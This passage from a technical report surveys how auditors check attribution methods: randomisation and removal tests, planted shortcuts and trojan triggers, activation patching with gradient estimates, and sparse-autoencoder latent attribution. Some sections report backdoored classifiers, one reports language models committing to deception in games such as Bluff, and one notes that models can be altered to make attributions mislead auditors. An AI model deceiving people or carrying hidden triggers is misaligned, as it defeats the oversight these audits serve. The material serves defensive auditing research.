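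Binder and colleagues saw the same effect in VGG-16, an image classifier. When they randomised every layer above layer 12, layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake unmarked. In ResNet-34, skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. When they randomised one layer, the logits before and after were significantly correlated, so a faithful attribution map should not have changed completely.

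The test result also depends on the similarity measure. The three-pixel maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image transformer with built-in explanation maps. After the researchers randomised all the weights, the maps for 28 images had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals but a rank correlation of −0.163. The top tenth of patches overlapped by 11%, about what chance would give.

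The same paper calls integrated gradients the most clearly parameter-sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its figures support this on only two. The overlap of the top patches was 23% for integrated gradients, higher than for the built-in maps.

Comparing maps may also miss differences in how they were computed. *Playing the Network Backward* describes each backward pass as a distribution over routes through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even when their maps looked alike. An auditor running the randomisation test should therefore keep the signs of the attributions, use several similarity measures and include a noise map for comparison.

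### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

If a map ranks the inputs correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should change the output more than removing others. Testing this can give different results from the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with patches from a blurred copy and measured how well each map matched the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test gives the opposite order.

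The main objection to removal tests is that the altered inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with parts covered by grey squares may confuse a classifier because it looks odd, regardless of what the squares cover. Blurring those parts instead reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

The collinear model 3x1 + x2 from the previous section shows the difficulty. In its data, x1 always equals x2. At (1, 1) the output is 4, and setting x1 to 0 lowers it to 1. But (0, 1) never occurs in the data, so training did not constrain the output there. A different network could fit the same data perfectly and output any value at (0, 1).

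One response is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Both sets have gaps, so the test images resemble those the network was trained on. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary of the results, many popular methods ranked pixels no better than random, and the ranking of the methods varied between datasets.

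ROAR retrains the model, however, so it tests whether the highlighted inputs hold information that the others lack, while an auditor needs to know what one particular model uses. If we delete x1 from the collinear data and retrain, the new model can compute 4x2 and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count x1 as unimportant, although the original model took three quarters of its output from x1. Retraining a large language model for each attribution method would also be too expensive.

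#### Equal scores, different explanations

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on six networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. At each step a network chooses the next stop. Removing the customer that the gradient method ranked highest changed this choice in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the network. Averaged over the six networks, the three methods were within two percentage points of each other.

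The three methods nevertheless attributed the decisions to different inputs. For the networks with a standard attention encoder, gradients assigned about 60% of the attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. DeepLIFT assigned the largest share to the current state of the route. A dispatcher who asked why the network had skipped a customer could therefore get a different answer from each method, even though the methods were equally faithful.

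The removal test couldn't have settled this disagreement, because removing a customer removes its location, demand and time window together. To find out whether time windows or demand mattered more, an auditor would have to change only the time windows, then only the demands, and compare the results. Similarly, deleting a whole paragraph from a language model's input does not test a claim about one phrase in it.

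Afifi also ran the removal test on networks with random weights. For the attention encoder, removing the top customer changed 27% of the random network's choices and 47% of the trained network's. For one of the graph encoders, which have the road network's structure built in, the figures were 12% and 49%. Afifi takes the 27% as a sign that part of the attention encoder's attribution comes from its architecture. But an accurate method should find influential inputs in a random network too, so the 27% alone doesn't show that the maps don't depend on the weights. Removing random customers from the trained networks would have been a more direct control.

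#### Comparing maps with human annotations

Localisation tests compare an attribution map with a region that people have marked. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays in which seven methods, including Grad-CAM, all located clinical findings significantly less well than radiologists did. Part of the gap may come from classifiers that use evidence outside the marked regions.

Fine-tuning can also change which areas a map highlights without changing the prediction. In the X-ray experiment mentioned earlier, Elangovan and Ting used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both close relatives of Grad-CAM, on 2,430 images that every model classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. They measured how much the highlighted areas from before and after overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. With LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.78 for InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, it was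 0.64 and 0.69, so the two models swapped places in the stability ranking.

One benchmark compared 17 attribution methods on 20 measures of quality, in 7,560 combinations. The measures conflicted, so their rankings of the methods were unreliable. Planting a fault in a model gives researchers a firmer standard, because they then know what the model relies on.

### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Real classifiers learn shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a network that was trained to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. They also planted shortcuts of their own.

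They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They then checked that the trained model relied on the shortcut by adding it to images of other classes. If this changed the model's prediction to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of those images, they counted it as a shortcut model. For a model to count as normal, the figure had to be below 10% for every shortcut and class.

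An ideal map for a shortcut model would highlight only the tag. The researchers used SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely the maps for tagged images matched this ideal. They also scored maps from normal models, which ignore the tag, so a high score for those models is a false alarm.

| Method | Bone age, shortcut | Bone age, normal | Knee, shortcut | Knee, normal | Dogs, shortcut | Dogs, normal |
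|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in shortcut models, which used it, and only a little less in normal models, which did not. An auditor would therefore have learned very little from a bright tag about which kind of model it was. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for normal models than for shortcut models. Guided Backpropagation had the best scores for shortcut models but also the most false alarms.

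Results for the stripes were similar. None of the methods detected the background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A blur has no object to highlight, and a hidden fault in a language model may be equally diffuse, such as a response to the tone of a prompt.

Usually an auditor doesn't know the shortcut and has only ordinary images. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut and normal models on images without the tag. They concluded that the methods would not reveal an unknown shortcut. The maps did differ for three of the methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak. But the maps of two normal models may differ as much, and an auditor rarely has a normal version of the same model for comparison.

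Their practical advice is limited to confirming a suspected visible shortcut. An auditor can do this by computing the attribution on an input that contains the shortcut, for the class the shortcut predicts. Given the false alarms, it is sensible to then remove the shortcut from the input and run the model again, which directly tests whether the model depends on it.

There is less evidence on text. Adebayo and colleagues report that in 2021 Bastings and colleagues used a similar procedure to plant shortcuts in text classifiers. The performance of an attribution method depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that found one planted shortcut will find another.

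### Planted triggers

A trojan is a planted fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier. A smiley emoji anywhere in an image made the network classify it as "bullfrog", and a fork in a natural photograph made it choose "cicada". Some triggers worked on only one class of image, such as a green star that worked only on wallets. Patches such as the emoji succeeded in 92% to 98% of attempts, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

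The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on this network and on VGG-19, using images that already contained a trigger patch. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and the area covered by the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. The task was easier than a real audit, in which the auditor would first have to find an image with the trigger.

They then tried seven methods that need no such image. These methods construct an input that produces the chosen output, mostly by the same kind of optimisation as gradient searches for failures. The most successful adjusted the internal variables of an image generator until the generator produced a patch that fooled the classifier. For each trojan, the researchers generated 100 patches or images with each method and kept the ten best. People then tried to recognise the trigger in them.

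Casper and colleagues conclude that these methods achieve more than attribution with less information, though they still leave much room for improvement. The methods had an important advantage, however, because they were given the target output. An auditor without that information could try each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in turn, but there is no comparable list of everything a language model might do wrong.

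Attribution may still be useful once a search has found a suspicious input. If a long prompt makes a model misbehave, an auditor can use an attribution map to choose which sentences to remove first. Casper and colleagues' result is a reason to compare this approach with a trivial method, such as removing the most unusual sentences first.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether several kinds of visualisation differ between normal models and models with planted backdoors or other faults. The visualisations revealed highly abnormal models but often missed subtle faults. They also often failed to identify the inputs that triggered the abnormal behaviour, such as images containing a shortcut. A normal-looking visualisation is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.

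Nobody in these experiments tried to hide the fault from the attribution method, but Sarpong and Commey note that people can alter a model to make its attributions misleading while hardly changing its outputs.

### People and automated auditors

Users can overlook useful information in an attribution map or come to believe something false because of it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

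Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the most influential training images, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how a class score responds to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". TCAV also uses gradients, taking the derivative of the score along a direction in the activations that represents the concept. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

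| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. SmoothGrad helped somewhat: with or without a warning, its users rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal model, while the control group did not rate it lower in either case. But the SmoothGrad users' median rating of the shortcut model was 3, which is neutral, and a safety audit that was neutral about a faulty model would have failed.

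TCAV's success also depended on someone having named the right concept, so it is better suited to testing a suspicion than to finding an unexpected fault. Warnings may also be a problem, because they lowered the control group's opinion of the normal model but not of the faulty one.

Simpler aids can work as well as attribution. In a large 2021 study cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that attribution maps helped people with image tasks no more than showing them the most similar training images. Users also have to choose between conflicting maps. In a survey cited by Elangovan and Ting, 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and they had no standard way to resolve the conflict.

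#### A classifier that reads the maps

People may miss differences that a program can detect. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relied on a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30.

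With attribution maps as input, it was right 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also right 84% to 90% of the time on images without the shortcut, as long as they belonged to the class that the shortcut predicted. The maps thus contained evidence of the shortcut even when the image did not, often in a form that people could not see.

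The study also casts doubt on the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2022. In a synthetic test by Cardozo and colleagues, the score for known shortcuts was 1.000 for perfect maps and 0.965 for pure noise, a difference that would be easy to overlook. Their classifier was 82% accurate with the perfect maps and 51% accurate with noise, so its accuracy is easier to interpret.

The classifier was more accurate with influential training images than with attribution maps for all three shortcuts, reaching 80% to 89%. In the study with people, participants shown the same kind of explanation responded no differently to normal and faulty models. The two studies used different images and models, but the contrast suggests that a poor result with human users doesn't prove that an explanation is uninformative.

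Such a classifier would be hard to use in a real audit. It needs no description of the shortcut, but it learned from 70 models that all had the same one, and Cardozo and colleagues did not test it on a kind of shortcut missing from its training. Training 200 small networks takes little compute, but no developer would train 200 large language models to audit one. An auditor could fine-tune many copies of a smaller model with different planted faults and train a classifier on those, but would have to show that the classifier also works on the larger model and on faults that nobody planted.

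## Attributing behaviour to components, checked against exact interventions

Attribution to a network's internal components is easier to check than attribution to its inputs. An auditor can replace a component's activation during a run and measure the change in the output. The component may range from one MLP neuron to a whole layer. Exact measurement takes a separate run for every component, so researchers estimate the effects with gradients and compare some of the estimates with the exact values.

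### Replacing one activation

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. In an example from Kramár and colleagues, Michael and Jessica go to a bar, Michael gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Jessica". In the contrasting prompt, Ashley gives the drink. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt (the clean run) and record the metric, such as the log-probability of "Jessica".
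2. Run it on the contrasting prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the clean metric from the new one.

The clean input to the two-unit network is (2, 2), and the contrasting input is (1, 1). The hidden units are (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 0) in the contrasting run, and the outputs are 11 and 3. Overwriting h1 alone with 1 in the clean run gives an output of 8, so its effect is −3. Overwriting h2 alone with 0 gives 6, so its effect is −5.

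Patching also works in reverse, by placing a clean activation into the contrasting run. Roughly, the first version tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. The two can give opposite results, as in the earlier saturation example, min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 in the clean run and a = b = 0 in the contrasting run. Overwriting a in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring a in the contrasting run raises the output from 0 to 1. For min(a, b), overwriting a lowers the output from 1 to 0, and restoring it changes nothing.

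Researchers often report the reverse version as the share of the gap that the patch restores:

score = (patched − contrasting) / (clean − contrasting)

In the two-unit network, restoring h2 in the run at (1, 1) raises y from 3 to 8, giving a score of 0.625. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) applies this score to models that cite documents placed in their prompts. Its metric is the logit of an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus the logit of a full stop. The analysis covers only prompts for which this difference was clearly positive in one run and clearly negative in the other. This reduces noise, but the results may not hold for borderline cases.

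### The gradient estimate

Let a be a component's activation in the clean run and a′ its activation in the contrasting run. Setting the step in the first-order approximation to a′ − a gives

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

The right-hand side is the attribution-patching estimate. Apart from its sign, it is gradient times input with the contrasting run as the baseline. One backward pass on the clean run gives the gradients for all components.

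For the two hidden units, the gradient is (3, 5) and both differences are −1, so the estimates are −3 and −5. These are exact because y is linear in h1 and h2. If the auditor instead patches the sum inside h2, before the ReLU, the sum falls from 1 to −1. The estimate is then 5 × (−2) = −10, but the true effect is −5. If the auditor swaps the two runs, the sum starts at −1, where the gradient is zero, so the estimate is 0 but the true effect is 5. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the nonlinear step, where the exact effect is the same but the estimate is more accurate.

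A vector associated with a behaviour, such as backtracking, can take the place of the difference a′ − a, so no second prompt is needed. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the gradient by such vectors to choose the layer at which to add each one, then confirmed on 50 new tasks that adding it changed the behaviour.

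### Edges, paths and relevance rules

An edge is a direct connection from one component to another. Because later components read a sum from the residual stream, an auditor can change what one of them receives from one earlier component without changing the other edges. In the two-unit network at (2, 2), lowering x1 to 1 reduces y by 11. Lowering it only for h1 reduces y by 6, and only for h2 by 5. To estimate an edge's effect, the auditor multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient with respect to the later component's input. One backward pass still covers every edge. Exact patching would need a separate run for each, and the 70-billion-parameter example model has about 13 million pairs of heads in different layers.

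Path methods apply integrated gradients to the move from a to a′. For the sum inside h2, the gradient is 5 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 2.5, which gives the correct effect of −5. One version moves all components together to avoid separate backward passes for each component, but its gradients also reflect the changes in the other components.

Relevance patching keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. A related method, GIM, changes how the backward pass treats softmax and normalisation. When Zhang and Wang tested GIM on individual heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that GIM was designed for a different aim, finding sets of connections that together reproduce a behaviour.

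### How the estimate misses components

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with exact effects and with other fast methods. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated each neuron, or each part of an attention head, as a separate component at every token position. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest exact effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching components in random order or in groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

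An estimate that is too high does little harm because exact patching will reveal the error, but a component whose estimate is far too low is never patched exactly, so the error goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates and corrected for them in a method called AtP*.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in first-order estimates. An attention head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with a query vector from the current position. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights. With two positions, a score gap of 6 gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to the gap is only 0.0025. If the contrasting key changes the gap to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the first-order estimate of the fall is only 0.03. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly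 and uses the gradient only for the layers after them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

Misses also occur when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through one later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.01. GradDrop counters this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In a model with ten layers, the estimate would be 1.00 with the later layer blocked, 0 with the head's own layer blocked, and 0.01 in the other eight passes. GradDrop divides the sum by nine instead of ten, because blocking the head's own layer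 always gives 0, and the result is 0.12.

The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its estimate must have been low for another reason, perhaps because two indirect effects cancelled. GradDrop also helped less on averages over many prompts, because the cancellation varied from one prompt to another.

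#### Bounding what remains

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They set aside the components with the highest estimated effects (1,024 of them in one test) and patched random subsets of the rest, many components at a time. A component's effect is approximately the average result for subsets that contain it minus the average for subsets that do not. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a confidence level such as 99%, on the largest effect among the remaining components.

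Every run gives information about all the remaining components, so the check takes much less compute than patching each one separately. However, it assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up and that the results are roughly normally distributed. The limit also applies only to the prompts tested.

### Correcting for curvature

The error of the estimate has a leading term that depends on second derivatives. With d = a′ − a and H the Hessian of the metric with respect to the component's activation:

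exact effect − estimate = ½ dᵀHd + remainder

For f(a) = a², moving a from 1 to 3 changes f by 8. The first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the second-order term adds the remaining 4. Zhang and Wang compute this term with the Hessian-vector products described earlier. For large changes, they split the move into several steps and apply the correction to each step.

Zhang and Wang also investigated where the curvature comes from. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). A simple correction using only the activation function's curvature therefore failed and gave errors above 750%. They conclude that local fixes such as those in AtP* are incomplete. But they left AtP* out of their comparison because it works on different components, so they did not measure how much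 error it leaves.

Their main test covered 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they divided the mean absolute error by the range of exact effects. The table gives results for completing a name, as in the Michael and Jessica example, and for completing a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
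|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well for names in most models. For Pythia-410M, the change in activations was too large for a quadratic approximation, and a single step more than doubled the error. The correction hardly helped for facts. Averaging each head's gradient over ten points did no better on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and both methods left an error of about 41%. With enough points, averaging must give the exact effect, so either ten points were far too few or something other than curvature contributed to the error.

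Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score may therefore be more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly than for deciding which estimates to trust. For example, one GPT-2 head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The score flagged the head, but the correction raised it only to 12th, whereas one exact patch would have given its actual effect.

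### Learning from a few exact measurements

Exact patches can also help correct the estimates for components that nobody patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, start from an example on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors on another. They present this as a toy example, but it suggests the errors follow a pattern.

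The Guided-AP method can work on a single prompt. It patches a small sample of neurons, chosen to include both high and low estimates, and finds the median error of their estimates. It adds this median to the estimate of every neuron it has not patched, then uses the rest of its budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The median is useful because a few extreme errors can greatly raise the mean. For sample errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20.

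With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma 2 9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma, however, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so an auditor who wants only the leading components gains little from the correction.

The choice of which neurons to sample mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the others, the results got worse in eight of nine settings, and the error nearly doubled on two Gemma tasks. An auditor therefore cannot judge the whole screen by the accuracy of its largest estimates.

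Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct estimates of the component's average effect on new ones. On the facts task, this reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79% on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the names task, it raised the error by 52% on one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because components with large estimates were overrepresented in the earlier measurements. The researchers project that learning the corrections saves work overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, which suits a long study of one task better than an investigation of a single incident.

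### A model on which the estimates failed

Attribution patching can also fail across almost an entire model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) examined two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It altered the instructions by using synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming absent objects, or deleting the text. The metric was the error of the predicted movement relative to a recorded demonstration.

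They estimated the effect of each layer's attention output using 10,000 moments from the recordings, then patched a selection of layers to measure the exact effects. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, it was 0.089, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Instructions with a reversed direction, such as "left" changed to "right", produced the worst errors. At four layers of π0.5, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, but the exact effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. The size of the components may also matter, since Kramár and colleagues expected gradients to be less reliable for whole layers than for heads or neurons. But the whole-layer estimates for GR00T N1.7 were accurate. An auditor would have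 needed exact patches to discover which model had the problem.

### Heads involved in a deceptive commitment

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, May 2026) combines attribution patching with exact checks to study when a model commits to deceiving someone. It uses five settings in which deception is advantageous but no prompt asks for it. In the card game Bluff, for example, the model can make a false claim about the cards it has played. The rules of each setting determine whether the outcome counts as deceptive.

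To find where a model commits to deception, the researchers kept its reasoning up to a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and measured how often they ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised this rate by more than 30 percentage points, they counted that sentence as a commitment. They then took an honest sentence that the model had generated from the same point and used attribution patching to rank the attention heads, with the log-probability of the deceptive sentence as the metric.

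For each of four reasoning models, they selected the smallest group of top-ranked heads that at least halved the sentence's probability per token when patched with activations from the honest version. The groups contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total. On new Bluff examples, exact patching of these groups reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4%. In the other four settings, which were not used in the selection, the reductions were 30.7% to 77.3%. Patching random groups of the same size typically reduced the probability by less than 15%, but by about 27% for GPT-OSS-20B.

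These results are good evidence that the selected heads affect the deceptive sentence, but they do not show that the heads represent deception. The replacement activations came from a different sentence, so they may have lowered the deceptive sentence's probability by changing the model's wording. Merrill and Srivastava tested replacements from unrelated deceptive reasoning, which worked less well. A stricter control would take replacements from another deceptive sentence at the same point in the same reasoning. If those lowered the probability as much, the heads would probably carry information about wording rather than honesty.

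The researchers also tested behaviour directly on the smallest model. Pushing the selected heads towards their honest activations for 50 tokens reduced the deception rate only from 63.0% to 51.9%. The method is also limited to deception that begins with a sharp change, or "commitment", which appeared in 16% to 58% of deceptive reasoning traces, depending on the model. Some labels are questionable too, since in a maze game any advice that wasn't on a shortest route counted as deceptive, even if it was an honest mistake.

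### Screen, confirm and sample

These results support using gradients to choose which components to patch, then using exact patching to decide which effects to report. The auditor first fixes the metric and the contrasting prompt, then uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component. For queries and keys, the estimate should include the exact attention weights. Whole layers are few enough to patch directly.

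Next, the auditor patches the leading candidates one at a time and then together, because their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. A second-order correction is worth considering only when there are too many doubtful components to patch. The auditor should also patch a random sample of the remaining components and compare the measured effects with the estimates. If they are uncorrelated, as in π0.5, the candidates are little better than a random selection.

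For the model with 5,120 heads, screening and then patching the 100 top-ranked heads and 300 random others takes about 400 forward passes. If none of the 300 has an effect above some threshold, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining heads do. But 1% is about 50 heads, and a single important head would have only a 6% chance of being in the sample. Patching random subsets of heads gives a tighter limit if the heads' effects roughly add up. When much depends on the answer, it may be simplest to patch every head, though there are usually too many neurons to do the same for them.

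### What exact patching leaves open

An exact measurement can still miss a component that has a backup, as in the min(1, a + b) example. Backups may also become active only after a patch. Kramár and colleagues discuss evidence that later components compensate when an earlier one changes, which lowers the measured effect. Patching both components together reveals the dependence, but with 5,120 heads there are 13 million pairs to test. Restoring components one at a time in the contrasting run can find some backups with far fewer runs.

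The contrasting prompt also determines which components can show an effect. With (1, 1) as the contrast for (2, 2), patching h2 lowers the output of the two-unit network by 5. With (3, 1) as the contrast, h2 equals 1 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even though h2 contributes 5 to the output. If two prompts contain the same instruction to deceive and differ only in a name, patching may find the heads that handle the name and miss those that respond to the instruction. Averaging over prompts can also hide a component, because one that matters for only one prompt has a small average effect. An auditor should therefore try several contrasts and keep the results for individual prompts.

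Patched runs can also contain combinations of activations that never occur naturally, because the patched activation comes from one prompt while the rest of the network is processing another. Training may never have covered these combinations, as with the collinear inputs in the removal tests. The measured effect is then correct for the patched run but may differ from the component's effect in ordinary runs. Replacing activations with zeros or averages can make this worse, since those values may never occur in any run. If the auditor can change the component's activation by editing the prompt, a similar change in the output makes the patching result more credible, although the edit will usually change other components too.

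## Attributing behaviour to learned features, checked by steering

An auditor who has measured a neuron's effect exactly may still not know what the neuron contributed. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

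A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers units that are easier to interpret. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction, together with the number that measures how active it is on a given token, is called a latent. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by finding the vocabulary words whose vectors point in a similar direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o.

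Attributions to latents are also easier to average across inputs than attributions to pixels or words. The same latents exist at every token of every prompt, whereas the tenth word of one prompt is unrelated to the tenth word of another. An auditor can average a latent's attribution over many prompts to reduce the noise from the wording of any one of them.

### Deriving the score

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a score used at OpenAI to find which latents contributed to a completion, the text a model writes after a prompt. Let a be the middle-layer activation at one prompt token, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's direction, with length 1. The exact test replaces the activation's component along d, a·d, with its average, ā·d, and measures how much this raises the loss, the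 negative log-probability of the completion.

With two million latents, exact tests are impractical, so the researchers use the same first-order estimate as attribution patching. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a, then

score = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The first factor is the sensitivity of the loss to the latent, and the second is the latent's difference from its mean. The score has a minus sign because the test moves the latent back to its mean. A positive score means that this move would make the completion less likely. The researchers average the score over all tokens of the prompt.

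Some latents make almost any reply to a prompt more likely. To remove their influence, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion from the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract its score. They then average the differences over many pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. Suppose three latents have these values at one token:

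| Latent | Departure from mean | Gradient, bad completion | Gradient, good completion | Score, bad | Score, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Q | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | −0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P contributes most to the bad completion but nearly as much to the good one, so Q ranks first.

The score uses only the directions of the SAE's latents and ignores the part of the SAE that decides which latents are active. Two million directions cannot all be at right angles in a space with far fewer dimensions, so one latent's score can include part of another's. If the activation and the gradient both lie along one latent's direction, a second latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the first gets 36% of the first latent's score. Averaging over prompt tokens also leaves out any latent that departs from its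 mean only after the model starts writing.

### What could cause a completion and what did

Latent R has the largest gradients in the table but a score of zero, because its activation was at its mean. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that gradients identify the latents that could most increase the probability of a completion, while attribution identifies those that also contributed to it. Gradients are therefore better for choosing a steering direction, and attribution is better for explaining a reply. They recommend computing attribution on completions the model sampled, because its activations did not cause text that someone else wrote.

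A latent can also contribute by being unusually low. If a refusal latent is normally at 3 but is at 1 on some prompt, and its gradient is 0.2, the score is −0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. This is useful to auditors when they need to explain why a model didn't refuse.

### Two case studies

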